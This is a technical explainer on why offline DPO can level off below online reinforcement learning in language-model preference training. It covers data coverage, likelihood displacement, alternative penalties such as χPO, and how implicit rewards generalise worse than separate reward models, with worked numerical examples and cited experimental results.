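Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The source and the reference policy both choose among them uniformly, and raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A therefore beats B 73.1% of the time and C 88.1% of the time, and wins half of its contests with another copy of A. Its share of the winners is

w(A) = 2 × 1/3 × (0.500 + 0.731 + 0.881)/3 ≈ 0.469.

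Over many comparisons of A and B, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy's implicit rewards give A a 73.1% chance of beating B, which requires an implicit reward gap of exactly 1. The same reasoning applies to every other pair, so at β = 1 the probabilities must be in the ratio e² : e : 1. This is also the exact solution to the reinforcement-learning objective.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward |
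|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source and reference policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| SFT on winners, one round | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 1.27 |
| SFT on winners, two rounds | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 1.52 |
| SFT on winners, three rounds | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 1.70 |
| DPO or reinforcement learning, β = 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1.32 |
| DPO or reinforcement learning, β = 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.58 |
| DPO or reinforcement learning, β = 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.85 |

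One round of SFT gets about as much reward as reinforcement learning would with β at 2.4. SFT has no β to lower, but running more rounds has a similar effect. Ferbach and colleagues showed that if the rater chooses from a very large set of samples instead of two, t rounds give exactly the same policy as reinforcement learning with β = 1/t.

The SFT limit depends on the source but does not depend on the reference policy. The DPO limit depends on the reference policy and β, and how often the source writes each response does not affect it, provided that every response appears. If the source wrote A only 1% of the time and split the rest equally between B and C, SFT would end with A at 1.6%. DPO with the same uniform reference policy and β = 1 would still end with A at 67%, but it would need far more pairs.

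### DPO's limit is a setting

The three-response example is one case of the optimum that DPO and reinforcement learning share. β sets how far that optimum is from the reference policy. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this preference collapse because the policy ignores minority preferences.

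Reinforcement learning with a fixed reward model and a fixed β also has a limit, and once the policy reaches it, more prompts and samples add nothing. If either method has reached its limit, lowering β should move the policy further from the reference model without new labels. Whether true quality then improves depends on how accurate the learned rewards are.

The limit is often far from the starting model. Suppose the rewards of a model's responses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy's average reward would be 10 standard deviations above the starting model's, at a KL divergence of 50 nats. The starting model would write a response that good less than once in 10²³ attempts. No real dataset is enough to judge such responses reliably, and quality would probably start to fall long before the policy reached that average. A DPO run that levels off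 after a modest improvement at this β has almost certainly stopped improving for some reason other than reaching this limit.

Two papers appear to contradict this account. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that the quality of the preferred responses fundamentally limits DPO, and that nobody should expect the trained model to write much better ones. In the three-response example, however, the preferred responses have an average reward of 1.27 and DPO reaches 1.58 at β = 1. The paper's argument uses a formula that treats preferred and rejected responses as independent draws, which they are not when both come from the same pair. In this example, the formula gives the three responses probabilities of 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Even that policy has a higher average reward than the preferred responses, and a lower β would improve it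 further. The paper's experiments are harder to dismiss. Better preferred responses consistently improved DPO, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. These results are evidence about real training, which may stop well short of the theoretical limit.

The second challenge, from *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is that a poor reference policy can leave the optimal policy favouring the worse response. If the reference policy makes the worse response 20 times as likely as the better one, and the reward gap is 1 with β at 1, the optimal policy still makes it about 7 times as likely. β would have to fall below about a third before the optimal policy favoured the better response. The paper concludes that DPO and reinforcement learning pursue different objectives in such cases. That doesn't follow with unlimited Bradley-Terry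 labels, because the same flawed policy minimises the DPO loss. The example does show that both methods can reach a bad policy even with unlimited data.

### Which conditions can fail

Swamy and colleagues proved that DPO and reinforcement learning reach the same limit under certain conditions, so DPO can level off below reinforcement learning only if at least one of those conditions fails. A shortage of labels alone cannot create a gap between the two methods, but real networks and training runs respond differently to limited data.

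| Condition | What can go wrong | Explanation that starts from it |
|---|---|---|
| The pairs cover every response that the policy might write | The labels leave some rewards undetermined | Fixed data miss the trained model's responses |
| The policy and the reward model can express the same rewards, including the true ones | The two networks learn different things from the same labels | A separate reward model learns more |
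| Training finds the lowest loss | A good policy exists, but training doesn't find it from the available labels | Judging is easier to learn than writing |
| Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and both methods get the same labels and equally good tuning | The comparison measures the data or the settings | The plateau comes from data and tuning |

The Bradley-Terry condition can fail even when raters are perfectly consistent. If A always beats B, the formula requires an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy never writes B, whatever the value of β. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, note that small datasets create the same problem by making inconsistent raters look consistent. Raters who prefer A 80% of the time will all choose it in three independent comparisons about half the time,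 and a pair with only one label always looks unanimous. A reward model that fit these labels exactly would also produce infinite gaps. They argue that reward models in practice underfit such labels and give finite scores, which keeps the KL penalty effective, but that DPO loses this protection.

If a policy has too little capacity, DPO can make it worse even with unlimited labels. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) constructs a case with the same reward gaps as the example above. The policy has a single adjustable number, which raises B's probability relative to C's only by lowering A's. Nearly all the pairs compare B with C, so as DPO correctly learns that B is better than C, it moves the policy away from A, the best response. At β = 10, A's probability falls from 0.33 to 0.30 and the average reward from 1.00 to 0.97. Reinforcement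 learning on the true rewards would move the same policy toward A and raise the average reward to about 1.02. The example proves that this failure is possible, but language models have billions of adjustable numbers, so it doesn't show how much the failure matters in practice.

Coverage is the easiest condition to break. If the pairs contain only B and C, the DPO loss at β = 1 is lowest whenever B is e times as likely as C, whatever probability A has. A policy that writes A 5% of the time can therefore have the same loss as one that writes it 90% of the time. Pan and colleagues state that a DPO training step leaves the probability of an absent response unchanged. This is an idealisation, because a real network uses the same weights for every response. A's probability will change, but the labels don't determine the direction. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline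 alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) suspected poor coverage when offline training on a strong policy's responses failed to produce the improvement over that policy that theory predicted.

A reward model trained on the same pairs would also have to extrapolate to score A. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) attributes the difference to the KL penalty, which is an average over the policy's own responses and so requires sampling them. If the policy drifts towards A, reinforcement learning samples A and the penalty includes the drift. DPO's loss does not reflect the drift, because DPO draws no samples from the policy.

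## The view that fixed data miss the responses the trained model writes

A preference dataset usually contains only two responses to each prompt, but DPO training also changes the probabilities of responses outside the dataset, and the labels do not determine whether those probabilities rise or fall. On this view, offline training levels off because the policy moves towards responses that the pairs do not represent, and more pairs from the same source do not represent them either. Online training samples those responses once the policy starts producing them, so the reward model can score them and the KL penalty can limit them.

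Even if DPO and a reward model predict the raters' choices equally well on the dataset, the resulting policies can behave very differently outside it. The argument therefore does not assume that DPO has worse labels or learns less from them.

### Global and partial coverage

*The Importance of Online Data* turns this argument into a theorem. Suppose the responses in the dataset come from the reference policy. Global coverage means that

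π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_glo

for every policy π, prompt x and response y. In other words, no policy writes any response more than C_glo times as often as the source of the data does. "Every policy" includes one that always writes the same response, so C_glo must be at least 1 divided by the probability of the source's least likely response. With more than 10⁵¹⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, at least one has a probability below 10⁻⁵¹⁰, so C_glo for a real language model is above 10⁵¹⁰.

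Partial coverage requires the same inequality, with a constant C_ε, only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most ε.

The theorem compares DPO with online reinforcement learning that uses a fixed reward model. Let δ be the mean squared error of the learned rewards on responses from the dataset's source, and let R be the largest score, positive or negative, that the reward model can give. Apart from constant factors, each method's shortfall from the best possible policy is at most

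DPO: C_glo · √δ

Reinforcement learning: C_ε · √δ, with ε = 2R/β.

The proof starts from the fact that a policy optimised for slightly wrong rewards can do worse than the best policy only because of reward errors on responses that one of the two writes. Training limits the errors on responses from the dataset's source. If a policy writes some response C times as often as the source does, an error on that response can count C times as much. The bound therefore depends on how far the trained policy can move from the source.

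In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty limits how far the trained policy can move from the reference policy. The reference policy has zero KL penalty and an average score of at least −R, while the trained policy's average score is at most R. Since the trained policy does at least as well on the penalised objective, its penalty, β times the KL divergence, cannot exceed 2R. DPO has no such limit, because its loss includes only responses in the dataset.

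The proof that DPO can fail without global coverage uses three responses, and the reference policy writes only the first two. Suppose β is 0.1 and DPO's implicit rewards for those two are both too low by 0.05. Each of the two then has only 61% of the probability it should have, and the other 39% goes to the third response. The DPO loss doesn't change, because the two equal errors cancel. But the KL divergence is infinite, because the reference policy never writes the third response.

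A real language model gives every response some probability, so the infinite penalty is an idealisation. In practice, C_glo is still too large for the DPO bound to guarantee anything. The bound for reinforcement learning can guarantee almost as little. With R at 1 and β at 0.1, the KL divergence can reach 20 nats, and a response that the policy writes 10% of the time could then be e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷, times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Partial coverage is useful only if C_ε is reasonably small.

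The result also assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded. *The Importance of Online Data* acknowledges that reinforcement learning would fail in the same way if the score for the third response were unbounded. The assumption is realistic because developers commonly clip or normalise scores, but part of the advantage comes from bounded scores rather than from sampling.

### HyPO adds samples without adding labels

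If the missing KL control is the problem, a developer could keep DPO and add only that control. Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), from the same paper, does this by minimising

L_DPO + λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where λ sets the strength of the extra penalty. At each step, the algorithm computes the DPO loss on a batch of stored pairs. The current policy also writes new responses, and the algorithm uses them to estimate the KL divergence and push it down. Nobody labels the new responses, and there is no reward model.

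The team compared HyPO with DPO on TL;DR, using two Pythia models and three runs of each method. GPT-4 judged the win rates.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

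The win rate rose by four to six points. The gain for the smaller model is less certain, because its results had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points across runs. In a chat experiment with Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

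This is good evidence that sampling can help even when it adds no information about preferences. But HyPO's summarisation win rate was still below published results for PPO, which suggests that KL control is only part of the online advantage. *The Importance of Online Data* suggests that a separate reward model may generalise better.

### A policy that favours a response nobody compared

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an even simpler example. The reference policy writes y₁ and y₂ half the time each and never writes y₃. The dataset contains one pair, in which y₁ beats y₂. If the trained policy gives y₁ probability a and y₂ probability b, the DPO loss is

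L_DPO = log( 1 + (b/a)^β ).

The loss reaches its minimum of zero when b is zero, whatever the value of a, as long as a is above zero.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO policy in the table writes y₃ 90% of the time, although y₃ appears in none of the comparisons. PPO cannot reach this policy because its optimum only rescales the reference policy's probabilities, and the reference policy gives y₃ a probability of zero. More generally, Xu and colleagues proved that every policy PPO can reach from the best-fitting reward models also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimise the DPO loss.

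PPO's protection is weaker if the reference policy sometimes writes y₃. Suppose it does so once in a thousand responses, β is 0.1, and the reward model has learned to give y₂ a very low score. No label determines the score of y₃. If y₃ scores the same as y₁, the optimal policy writes y₃ about 0.2% of the time. This rises to 23% if y₃ scores 0.5 higher than y₁, and to 98% if it scores 1 higher. Reinforcement learning therefore fails in the same way when the reward model badly overrates unfamiliar responses.

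Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, using pairs that covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some uncovered responses too high, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low. These results support the theory in a case where the reference policy does write the uncovered responses.

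### PPO and DPO on safety and code in 2024

The same study compared the methods on language models current in 2023. The team trained Llama 2 7B to put safety first, using SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness scores below are relative to Beaver, the model released with the dataset.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset | 41.6% | −2.62 |
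| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO, after further SFT on SafeRLHF's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs in which both responses are unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs in which both are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

In iterative DPO, the policy writes new responses, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs before the next round. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but not on helpfulness. Further SFT moved the starting policy closer to the dataset and raised the share of safe responses by 16 points, as the coverage view predicts. But removing pairs with matching safety labels raised that share by another 24 points without any on-policy sampling. The choice of pairs therefore mattered at least as much as how closely the responses resembled the policy's own.

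The methods differed more on programming. For CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the models wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted 10 for the hidden tests. Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% of the problems after SFT, 22.4% after PPO and 3.2% after iterative DPO. After offline DPO, it wrote meaningless code and solved none. On the introductory problems of APPS, a second benchmark, the same model scored 38.6% after SFT, 44.4% after PPO and 34.2% after iterative DPO.

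PPO had an advantage beyond sampling in these comparisons, because its reward came from running each new program on test cases, whereas offline DPO had only a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs. The APPS result also fits poorly with the coverage view, since iterative DPO used the model's own programs with almost perfect labels and still did worse than SFT. PPO itself was unreliable without careful tuning. With small batches and no normalisation of the advantages, it scored only 18.0% on the same problems. For the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, even tuned PPO scored slightly below SFT, at 29.4% against 30.0%.

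### How a preferred response loses probability

DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected responses, so the loss can fall while both become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred responses' average log-probability. The lost probability has to go to other responses, which may be better or worse.

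The cause lies in how a model represents words. To choose the next token, it computes a score, called a logit, for each candidate by multiplying an internal vector for the text so far by a vector for that token. For simplicity, suppose each vector is a single number, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" increases the number for the text, because that raises the logit of "No" relative to that of "Never". An increase of 1 lowers the logit of "Never" by 1.5, lowers that of "No" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 1. "No" therefore gains 0.5 relative to "Never" but loses 2 relative to "Yes".

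Razin and colleagues found this effect in real models. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, and repeated this with ten prompts. When OLMo 1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. When Llama 3 8B learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" dropped from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" became more likely. Displacement can also be harmless. When the same model learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the tokens that gained probability were variants such as "yes".

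For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts the effect. Let H₊ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred response, and H₋ the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − ‖H₊‖².

The score is high when the model represents the two responses in similar ways. The team ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Training on groups with higher scores always lowered the probability of the preferred responses more, while training on groups with low scores raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the effect.

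The most serious failure came when Razin and colleagues tried to train models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two responses to each request from the model itself, labelled refusals as better, and trained with DPO. The refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the requests, so training mostly lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another and shifted probability towards compliance.

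All these pairs came from the starting policy, so an offline method can fail this way even when its data match the model it starts from. Fixing this did not require newer samples. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores increased refusals, as did training on human-labeled responses from a varied set of other models. The gain that Xu and colleagues saw from removing pairs with matching safety labels may have a similar explanation.

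Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) connect displacement to missing coverage in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They proved that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, in which the KL penalty applies only to the responses in the dataset. If t is the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, its term in the penalty is proportional to t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. The restricted penalty omits the terms for other responses, which would increase in the full KL divergence as probability moved to those responses. The optimal policy therefore cuts every response in the dataset to at most 37% of its original probability, provided that some response outside the dataset scores at least as highly, which is almost certain with only two responses per prompt.

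The proof describes the optimum of this second objective, which DPO training may not reach. In the team's experiment with Llama 3 8B Instruct on TL;DR, though, training moved steadily toward it. Among preferred responses that became less likely in the first pass over the data, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three passes.

A policy can also improve on its data through displacement. A simulation in *The Importance of Online Data* had 100 possible responses, and its 10,000 preference pairs covered only half of them, which did not include the best one. Because all the responses shared 16 underlying features, DPO could learn which features were good. It made the best response more likely even as the preferred responses in the dataset became less likely, and online reinforcement learning did the same. Without the shared features, DPO raised the probability of unseen responses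 without any information about their quality.

Displacement is probably more harmful in tasks where few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses this to explain why DPO tended to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning in several studies it cites. However, DPO's scores on MATH rose with more data in the *Margin Dynamics* experiment.

### Why more pairs from the same source add little

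Suppose a model writes an excellent kind of answer once in a million attempts. A dataset of 100,000 pairs from that model contains 200,000 responses, so it has only an 18% chance of including even one such answer. A million pairs would include about two. But if training has raised the rate to 1%, just 1,000 new pairs from the trained model would include about 20. Further labels on pairs from the original model would go to answers that the trained model no longer writes.

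Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, work out how large this difference can be. They study policies whose log-probabilities depend linearly on known features of each response, apart from the term that makes the probabilities add up to one. Their coverage constant, C, compares how much those features vary under the ideal policy with how much they vary under the source of the data. Let ε be the acceptable error in the policy's parameters, and R the largest allowed distance between the starting policy and the ideal one. Leaving out constants and small factors, the number of pairs required is

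offline: C/ε²

online DPO with fresh labels: the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε).

With C at 1,000, R at 5 and ε at 0.1, offline training needs about 100,000 pairs and online training about 3,900. Online training improves the policy with its first batch and draws the next batch from the improved policy. This improves coverage, so the next batch is more informative. Poor coverage multiplies the number of pairs offline training needs at every level of accuracy, but it raises the number online training needs only in the first few rounds.

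The offline figure is a worst case, and even then the error keeps falling in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many pairs, which can look like a plateau on a chart even though the error is still falling. The online result assumes correct new labels in every round. If a fixed reward model supplies the labels, the policy converges on that model's preferences, including its mistakes.

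Kim and colleagues tested this idea on Llama 3 8B Instruct, with a reward model as the judge. Offline DPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 32.0% to 41.3% after three passes over its data, while online DPO reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after its first, second and third rounds. On TL;DR, offline DPO peaked after one pass and then got worse, while online DPO kept improving over five rounds. But online DPO received new labels each round, while offline DPO reused old ones. Giving the offline run an equal number of new pairs from the starting policy would have been a better test of whether coverage or the number of labels explains online DPO's advantage.

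More pairs from the same source can make displacement worse. Razin and colleagues proved that adding a pair can lower the probability of the preferred response to another prompt, even when the two pairs do not contradict each other. New pairs would help more if they came from a source that produces responses like the trained policy's, or if they compared clearly different responses. More pairs from the old source would also help if it produced good responses fairly often but the dataset was too small to include many of them.

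This view therefore does not require every response to be fresh. Stored responses from a later policy should help an offline method too. Tang and colleagues tested this prediction by shuffling the responses from an online run. Kim and colleagues also proved that two rounds are enough if half of each batch comes from a distribution designed in advance to cover all the relevant features. That removes the dependence on C. But their design requires a calculation over all possible responses to every prompt, so it is not yet practical for collecting chat data.

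### Penalties that compensate for poor coverage

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask whether offline methods fail because the data lack the necessary information or because the algorithms use the data badly. If the algorithm is at fault, a better penalty could reduce the need for sampling. They argue that the KL penalty is too weak, because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation or χPO, replaces log z in the DPO loss with

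z + log z, where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

With the new term, a large increase in a response's probability requires a much larger reward gap. Suppose β is 0.1 and the rejected response keeps its original probability. To make the preferred response 100 times as likely, DPO needs a reward gap of 0.46, while χPO needs 10.4. A small error in the learned rewards can therefore no longer produce a huge change in the policy.

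This gives χPO a guarantee that DPO lacks. For any comparison policy π_c, let C_c be the average of π_c(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the responses that π_c writes. With a suitable β, χPO's average reward falls short of π_c's by at most an amount proportional to √(C_c/n). So the data need to cover only one good policy for χPO to do nearly as well as that policy, without sampling responses or collecting new labels.

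This protection also limits how much training can raise the probability of a good response. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the optimal χPO policy can make a response at most about 11 times as likely as before, compared with about 22,000 times under the KL penalty. A response that the reference policy writes once in a million attempts could rise to roughly 11 in a million under χPO, but to about 2% under DPO. The restriction prevents a serious failure if the response is bad, but it also means the policy will almost never write the response even if it is excellent. The guarantee also doesn't help when every policy that the data cover well is mediocre. The best β depends on how well the data cover the policy the developer hopes to match, and the developer does not know this coverage. A default value gives a weaker guarantee, with C_c squared inside the root.

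Pipano and colleagues compared χPO and DPO with their own alternative, SquaredPO. Its penalty is lowest when a response's probability has not changed, which removes the incentive to make every response in the dataset less likely. The figures are win rates on TL;DR against the starting model, Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Passes over the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
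| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

Both alternatives prevented most of the damage from repeated training, but neither did much better than the starting model or showed the continued improvement that online methods sometimes achieve. DPO had the best score after one pass, although its lead over SquaredPO was not statistically significant and the team had chosen settings that suit DPO.

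A simpler fix adds an SFT term to the DPO loss to directly raise the probability of the preferred response. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that this largely suppressed the fall in preferred responses' likelihood. Razin and colleagues found that it prevented the drop in refusals, though removing similar pairs raised refusals further. Huang and colleagues proved that the SFT term cannot provide χPO's guarantee for general policies, since it does not sufficiently limit increases in the probability of other responses. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* also cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed the original after a correction for multiple comparisons. Changing the offline loss can make training safer, but there is little evidence so far that it produces the gains seen with fresh responses and labels.

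## The view that a separate reward model learns more from the same labels

The coverage argument works even if DPO and a reward model learn equally well from the labels, but several researchers have found that the reward model learns more. In their view, the difference arises before any reinforcement learning, when the developer fits each model to the preference pairs. The reward model, which has its own output layer, then ranks new responses more accurately than the implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy.

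Ordinary DPO doesn't use the implicit reward to score anything, but an error in that reward is also an error in the policy. This is because a DPO-trained policy is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward, as Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*.

### Ranking responses from unfamiliar sources

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained separate and implicit reward models on the same pairs, starting from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B or Mistral 7B. They measured accuracy as the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, so guessing gives 50%. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two kinds did about equally well, with the separate model ahead in 52% of the comparisons. On other datasets, the separate model was ahead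 in more than 90% of the comparisons, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

Those datasets differed from the training data in both prompts and responses, so the team also changed one at a time. They trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. They also kept the UltraFeedback prompts but replaced the responses with text from Llama 3 8B models, one of which had been through several rounds of DPO. The reward model did better in both tests. The second test is more relevant here, because online training with a fixed reward model depends on scoring text that a different policy wrote.

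Better ranking also produced a better policy. Lin and colleagues took a Gemma 2B model that DPO had already improved, had it write new responses, and trained it with DPO on pairs labelled by one kind of model or the other. The figures are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

| Source of the new labels | Before training | After offline DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
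| Separate reward model | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Implicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

Both runs sampled from the current policy and neither collected new human labels, so most of the difference probably comes from the scores. But the second round added only 0.3 points even with the separate reward model.

*RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark, tests generalisation across varied preferences. The implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B, a DPO-trained Llama model, averaged 55.4, while Skywork-Reward, a reward model built on a Llama model of the same size, scored 64.7. The two models had different training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the scoring method.

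### What one training pair teaches each model

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. They started both kinds from the same language model and used the same pairs and the same loss, so that only the calculation of the score differed. The reward model's score is

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y),

where h(x, y) is the model's internal vector after the last token of the response, and u is a list of weights of the same length. Liu and colleagues give that length as 4,096 for LLaMA 7B. The implicit reward has no such weights. It comes from the probabilities of the individual tokens.

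To see what the difference does, Razin and colleagues calculated how one small training step on a pair changes the score of some other response y′ to a prompt x′. They assumed that training changes only the output weights and leaves the internal vectors alone. For the reward model, the change is proportional to

h(x′, y′) · [ h(x, y₊) − h(x, y₋) ].

The score rises if the new response's vector is more similar to the preferred response's vector than to the rejected one's. These vectors largely encode meaning, so a paraphrase of a good answer should also raise the score, even if it shares no words with the original.

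For the implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two preceding contexts by a coefficient. If a is the new response's token, b is the training token, and p and q are the model's next-token probabilities at those two positions, the coefficient is

ρ = [1 if a = b, otherwise 0] − q(a) − p(b) + Σ p(v) q(v),

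where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Terms from the rejected response enter with a minus sign. The coefficient is positive when the tokens match. It tends to be negative when they differ but each would have been likely in the other's place, which is often true of synonyms. Training on a good answer can therefore lower the implicit reward of the same answer in other words.

Suppose a model is asked whether it agrees with a statement, and "Yes" is labeled better than "No". The model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, "No" and "Sure" 0.2 each, and "Never" 0.1. For simplicity, let the reward model's internal vectors be single numbers that represent agreement: 1 for "Yes", 0.9 for "Sure", −0.9 for "Never" and −1 for "No". One small training step on this pair changes the scores as follows, up to a scale factor for each column.

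| Response | Role in training | Change in the reward model's score | Change in the implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | Preferred | +2.0 | +0.7 |
| "Sure" | Unseen | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| "Never" | Unseen | −1.8 | −0.3 |
| "No" | Rejected | −2.0 | −1.3 |

The reward model has learned that agreement is good. The policy has learned that the word "Yes" is better than the word "No", but its implicit reward has fallen equally for the two unseen words, so it still can't rank them. Razin and colleagues proved that, with frozen internal vectors and one-token responses, the implicit reward's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at exactly 50% however long training lasts. The reward model ranks a pair of unseen tokens correctly if their vectors differ in roughly the same direction as those of the training pairs. It has no such advantage if the vectors do not reflect what raters care about.

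### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

The gap was even larger in a small experiment than in the theorem. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that expressed agreement and four that expressed disagreement, and trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement. This time training updated all the weights. The reward models and the implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward models were still perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only 2% of the time. The negative coefficients make this near-total reversal possible in longer responses.

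A model trained on only eight responses can easily learn to rely on particular words. Real preference datasets are far more varied, so the team also trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback or on RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions. For the reworded UltraFeedback tests, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish.

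| Trained on | Tested on | Reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics pairs from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

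The fifth row supports the theory most clearly. The implicit reward scored almost perfectly on mathematics in the style of its training data, but little better than guessing on mathematics in another style. The third row is an exception, because after training on chat the implicit reward was about ten points better than the separate reward model on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for this. The evidence supports an advantage for reward models on reworded responses, but not on unfamiliar data in general.

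The first row is also hard to reconcile with earlier tests by Lin and colleagues, who found no gap on new pairs from the training dataset. Razin and colleagues attribute the ten-point gap on new UltraFeedback pairs to wording, since the new responses express familiar kinds of content in different words. The same should have been true in the earlier tests. The two teams used different models and training settings, and neither study shows which difference matters.

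The reward models also separated responses more widely. On new UltraFeedback pairs, their scores for the two responses differed by 1.01 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.81 for the implicit rewards. A wider gap helps reinforcement learning, which makes slow progress when all the sampled responses score about the same.

### Other explanations for the accuracy gap

Razin and colleagues proved that a policy's implicit reward can separate correct answers from incorrect ones without the policy learning to write correct answers. This counts against one obvious explanation, that an implicit reward might be harder to learn because the policy must make a correct answer more probable to raise its score. A policy can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while making correct answers at most e^(δ/β) times as likely as before. With δ at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the factor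 is about 148. If the reference policy finds a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new policy could rank every correct answer above every incorrect one and still find a correct answer in fewer than 150 attempts per trillion.

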